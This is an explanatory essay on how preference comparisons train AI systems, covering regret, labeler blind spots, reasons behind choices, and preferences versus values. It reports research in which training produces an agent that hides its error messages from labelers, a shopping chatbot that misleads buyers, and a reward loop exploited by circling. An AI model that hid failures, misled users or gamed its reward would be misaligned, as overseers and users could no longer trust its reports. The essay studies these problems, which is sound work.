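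The quality of a decision can differ from the reward it brings. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket happens to win. If people choose by the quality of decisions but developers read their choices as reports of reward, the fitted scores don't measure what the developers think they do.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the fitted numbers then approximate each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for any other. A system that treats these numbers as rewards still chooses the best actions, because any other behaviour totals less than zero. The mistake is therefore harmless if the numbers are exact, but fitted numbers contain errors. If the numbers along a route that returns to its starting point add up to slightly more than zero,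 the van can keep raising its total by driving in circles and never deliver anything. Knox and colleagues think the harmless case helps explain why learning from comparisons works so well, even though its usual assumption describes people poorly.

Reward and regret predict the same preference between two answers to the same prompt if nothing follows them, but the predictions can differ in a longer conversation. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter but doesn't mention the job. One reply is a generic letter, and the other asks what the job is. A labeler who judges only how useful the reply is by itself will probably prefer the letter, while one who considers later turns may prefer the question. Developers typically train the model to raise the score of each reply and ignore later turns. This is shortsighted if the score measures immediate usefulness, but correct if labelers have already taken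 later turns into account. The labels alone don't show how the labelers judged.

### What labelers cannot see

A labeler who chooses by regret has to know what the best behaviour would have been. But labelers often don't even know what the system did, because an AI agent may run commands or read web pages that they never see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF learns from such labelers, assuming that each one forms a belief about what happened from each visible record and prefers the record with the higher expected value.

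In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second package. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. Suppose a labeler who sees a log that mentions only the driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent tried the second package, failed and hid the error. If hiding an error makes a failure one point worse, the values are:

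| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second package installs | 11 | Both installed | 11 |
| The agent stops after the driver | 1 | Driver installed | −0.2 |
| The second package fails, error logged | −4 | Driver installed, then an error | −4 |
| The second package fails, error hidden | −5 | Driver installed | −0.2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but the Bradley–Terry formula implies that this labeler prefers its log to the honest one 98% of the time. If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that logs its errors is worth 3.5 on average, and an agent that hides them is worth 3.0. To the labeler, the first agent still seems worth 3.5, but the second seems worth 5.4, so training produces the agent that hides errors. The labeler's 20% estimate may have been fair for the agent before training. More labels of the same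 kind would only confirm the result.

In this example, the honest agent gets the higher score only if the labeler's suspicion is above 83%. But too much suspicion also causes problems. Sometimes the second package is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after installing the driver. A very suspicious labeler takes the resulting short log as a sign of concealment, so training teaches the agent to attempt the second installation openly to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and call hiding failures deceptive inflation. They prove that if each outcome always produces the same record, any suboptimal policy that RLHF selects must show at least one of these faults.

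Developers could try to correct for what labelers can't see, but choices depend on both beliefs and values. A second labeler might think that hiding an error makes a failure 25 points worse but suspect it only 4% of the time. This labeler also values the short log at −0.2, and so makes the same choices as the first. Nobody could tell from their comparisons that the second labeler detests concealment while the first hardly minds it.

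Even exact knowledge of a labeler's beliefs may not be enough to recover how they value each outcome. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the labeler's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

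That analysis uses mathematical models of labelers, but Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in real people. In *RLHS*, they recruited 200 participants to test two of their shopping chatbots, one trained on immediate reactions and the other on judgements made after a simulated outcome. Participants needed a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products did. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

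| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reactions | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, even though one chatbot was misleading its customers. The study shows that people can fail to notice misleading advice until they see the result. But a language model supplied the judgements used in training, so the study doesn't measure how often human feedback leads to such advice.

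### Looking for the reasons behind choices

Even a well-informed choice can have several explanations, and researchers have tried to narrow them down by looking for patterns across many comparisons.

Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices in a dataset as possible. This reverses Constitutional AI, which uses such principles to produce comparisons. A language model first proposes principles that could explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests them against the data and discards those that do badly. One use of the list is to detect biases in human feedback.

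A list can do well on this test without containing the labelers' reasons if qualities such as length and accuracy are correlated in the data. A list that does well summarizes the labelers' behaviour in a form that a language model can apply.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin with how the two answers in a pair differ:

1. They convert both answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
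2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference with a few features from a fixed set. They used 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.
3. A language model looks at examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

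The team applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so a small vocabulary can account for much of what a reward model learns about subjective requests. Some of the estimated effects were large:

| Source of the comparisons | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
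|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Anthropic | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

The result for clarifying questions is what we would expect if labelers judge each reply by its immediate usefulness, but they may also have found the questions unnecessary. The largest effect in the table, the penalty for answers about sustainability, is just as hard to interpret. People who reject these answers may dislike environmentalism, assume that green options cost more, or resent getting advice they didn't ask for. A reward model could learn the same penalty in all three cases, but the penalty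 would reflect a disagreement about values only in the first.

Some labelers in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features are therefore somewhat related to the reasons people give, although many explanations are vague enough to match by chance. Movva and colleagues also caution that a feature may only accompany whatever influenced people's choices. Researchers could test for a causal effect by changing one feature of an answer, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether people's choices change.

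They also fitted separate weights for individual labelers on Community Alignment, where Eldagla and colleagues had found no benefit from personal weights. A few examples from each person improved predictions of that person's other choices. This supports the suspicion that the earlier null result had more to do with the features Eldagla and colleagues used than with the labelers.

A more direct approach is to ask people for reasons when they choose. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* does this in a foraging task with mushrooms that differ in colour, shape and weight. Participants say which mushroom they prefer and which features they prefer. If someone explains a choice by colour and shape, we can infer that they probably don't care about weight. We then learn about three features from one answer, instead of getting a single yes or no. But people don't always know their own reasons, as Nisbett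 and Wilson's experiment on the halo effect showed.

Knowing the reasons behind the votes wouldn't tell developers which preferences to act on. When Movva and colleagues relabeled Arena comparisons in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals, a measure of safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. But the researchers had to decide for themselves that the dislike of refusals was a mistake and the liking for bulleted lists was acceptable, because they couldn't tell this from the votes.

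### Preferences and values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the measure of value, partly because people form preferences from their values and much of the content of those values is lost in the process. For example, someone may reject one answer because it is cruel and another because it is dishonest. Calling an answer cruel or dishonest describes it as well as condemning it, while giving it a low score only condemns it.

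They also argue that the standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine which ones are acceptable. A person who always prefers the crueller of two jokes can be consistent. Even consistency may be too much to require, since values can be incommensurable and a reasonable person need not maximize a single quantity.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. Human professions already work somewhat like this. A good accountant doesn't falsify a client's tax return, even if the client would prefer it. Preferences still influence the standards, because negotiators have preferences too, but unlike labelers, negotiators have to give reasons that others can challenge.

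This criticism fits how people describe RLHF better than it fits some of what developers do. The InstructGPT team told its labelers to put truthfulness first, so they were partly applying a standard for assistants, even if they might have enjoyed a less truthful answer more. A score fitted to such judgements reflects more than what labelers like, though it still doesn't show which standard they applied.

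In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI system could follow, including instructions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose a user who has quarrelled with a colleague asks a chatbot for the angriest possible resignation letter. A system that follows instructions writes it. One that follows preferences might write a milder letter, if the user tends to pick milder drafts or would want one after a night's sleep. One that serves the user's interests considers whether they can afford to lose the job, whatever they want at the moment. One that follows moral values also considers the colleague, whom the letter may accuse unfairly.

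Comparisons are most directly evidence of preferences, usually the labeler's rather than the user's. Gabriel thinks people's deep moral disagreements make it unwise to build one person's values into AI. He recommends looking for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter distinguishes empirical alignment, which improves measurable performance on tasks, from value alignment, which aims at deeper and often contested values. It classifies current RLHF mainly as empirical alignment.

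#### In defence of preferences

Defenders of preferences can accept that many actual choices are poor guides to value. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that what matters is a person's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, the shoppers who bought the wrong television never truly preferred it. Their second rating is closer to their true preferences than their first, and the same reasoning applies to flattery and hidden errors.

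Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, from his account of the social good. This handles the person who likes cruel jokes, but it relies on a moral judgement that doesn't come from that person's preferences. Nobody can observe what a fully informed person would want, either. Full information might also change someone so much that their new preferences would no longer be a good guide to what suits them now. For example, learning about digestion in vivid detail could put a person off dinner without making dinner bad for them.

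Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson offered a more modest defence in 2009. They think preferences are often good evidence of what is good for people, though they reject the view that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. The evidence is good when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and are competent judges.

The evidential view seems the better defence of a reward model, because evidence can be strong on one subject and weak on another. Someone who has read a post and two summaries of it can probably judge which summary is clearer, but may not know which of two answers about inheritance law is correct. This view also suggests that developers should improve the score by giving labelers the facts they lack or finding more knowledgeable labelers, since more comparisons under the same conditions would repeat the same errors.

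### Where agreement comes from

Labelers may agree for several reasons. Some answers may really be better, morally or aesthetically, and labelers may recognize this. They may also have similar minds that respond to the same things, have grown up with the same conventions, or all be making the same mistake.

Comparisons alone can't show where people's preferences came from. Dumoulin and colleagues proved that fitting can recover the preferences behind people's choices, but their proof applies whatever the source of those preferences. For example, suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that labelers judge independently and are equally accurate on every pair. If each labeler is right with probability p, two of them agree on a fraction p² + (1 − p)² of pairs. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves that fraction unchanged, so labelers who agree on 72.6% of pairs could each be right about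 84% of the time or about 16% of the time.

In the first case, pooling judgements helps, as Condorcet showed in his work on juries. The majority of three labelers is right 93% of the time in the first case and wrong 93% of the time in the second. Yet every statistic developers could calculate from the labels, including the reward model's accuracy, could be identical in the two cases. To tell the cases apart, developers need something outside the comparisons, such as questions whose answers they already know.

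Other kinds of evidence can separate some of the explanations:

| Source of agreement | If the same people learn more facts | If people from other cultures judge the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers really are better | Agreement lasts or grows | Agreement mostly lasts |
| People have similar minds | Agreement mostly lasts | Agreement mostly lasts |
| People share a culture | Agreement mostly lasts | Agreement falls |
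| People make the same factual mistake | People change their choices | Depends on how widespread the mistake is |

Shared error is the easiest to test for. When Liang and colleagues told shoppers what they had really bought, the average rating of the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point. Showing each person the facts separately is a better test than letting people discuss a pair, because discussion can spread mistakes as well as remove them. Agreement can also come from both shared error and shared psychology, as it would if people everywhere mistook fluent answers for accurate ones.

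Existing datasets contain some evidence of local conventions. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit's users liked jokes and informality, while labelers in the Anthropic and PRISM datasets disliked them. These groups also judged different texts for different purposes, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the people. A better test would give the same pairs and instructions to people from several countries, including some who have little contact with English-language media. Awad and colleagues did something close to this with trolley dilemmas. In every country they studied, people found diverting the trolley more acceptable than pushing someone in front of it, which would be surprising if the judgement were only a local convention.

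Even universal agreement would not show whether people recognize something good or merely share a reaction. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection would have made people value things like caring for their children whether or not any independent moral truth supported it. If so, people's agreement is poor evidence of such a truth. Defenders of moral facts reply that natural selection also shaped people's ability to count, and arithmetic is still true. Street's supporters can answer that counting correctly helped our ancestors survive, but it is unclear why detecting independent moral truths would have.

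The same question arises about beauty. David Hume suggested in 1757 that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of experienced and unprejudiced critics. On this view, some judgements can be better than others even if beauty depends on human responses. Judgements from minds unlike ours could in principle help separate facts about what is good from human reactions. Present AI systems can't provide them because they learned from human writing, so their agreement with people is not independent.
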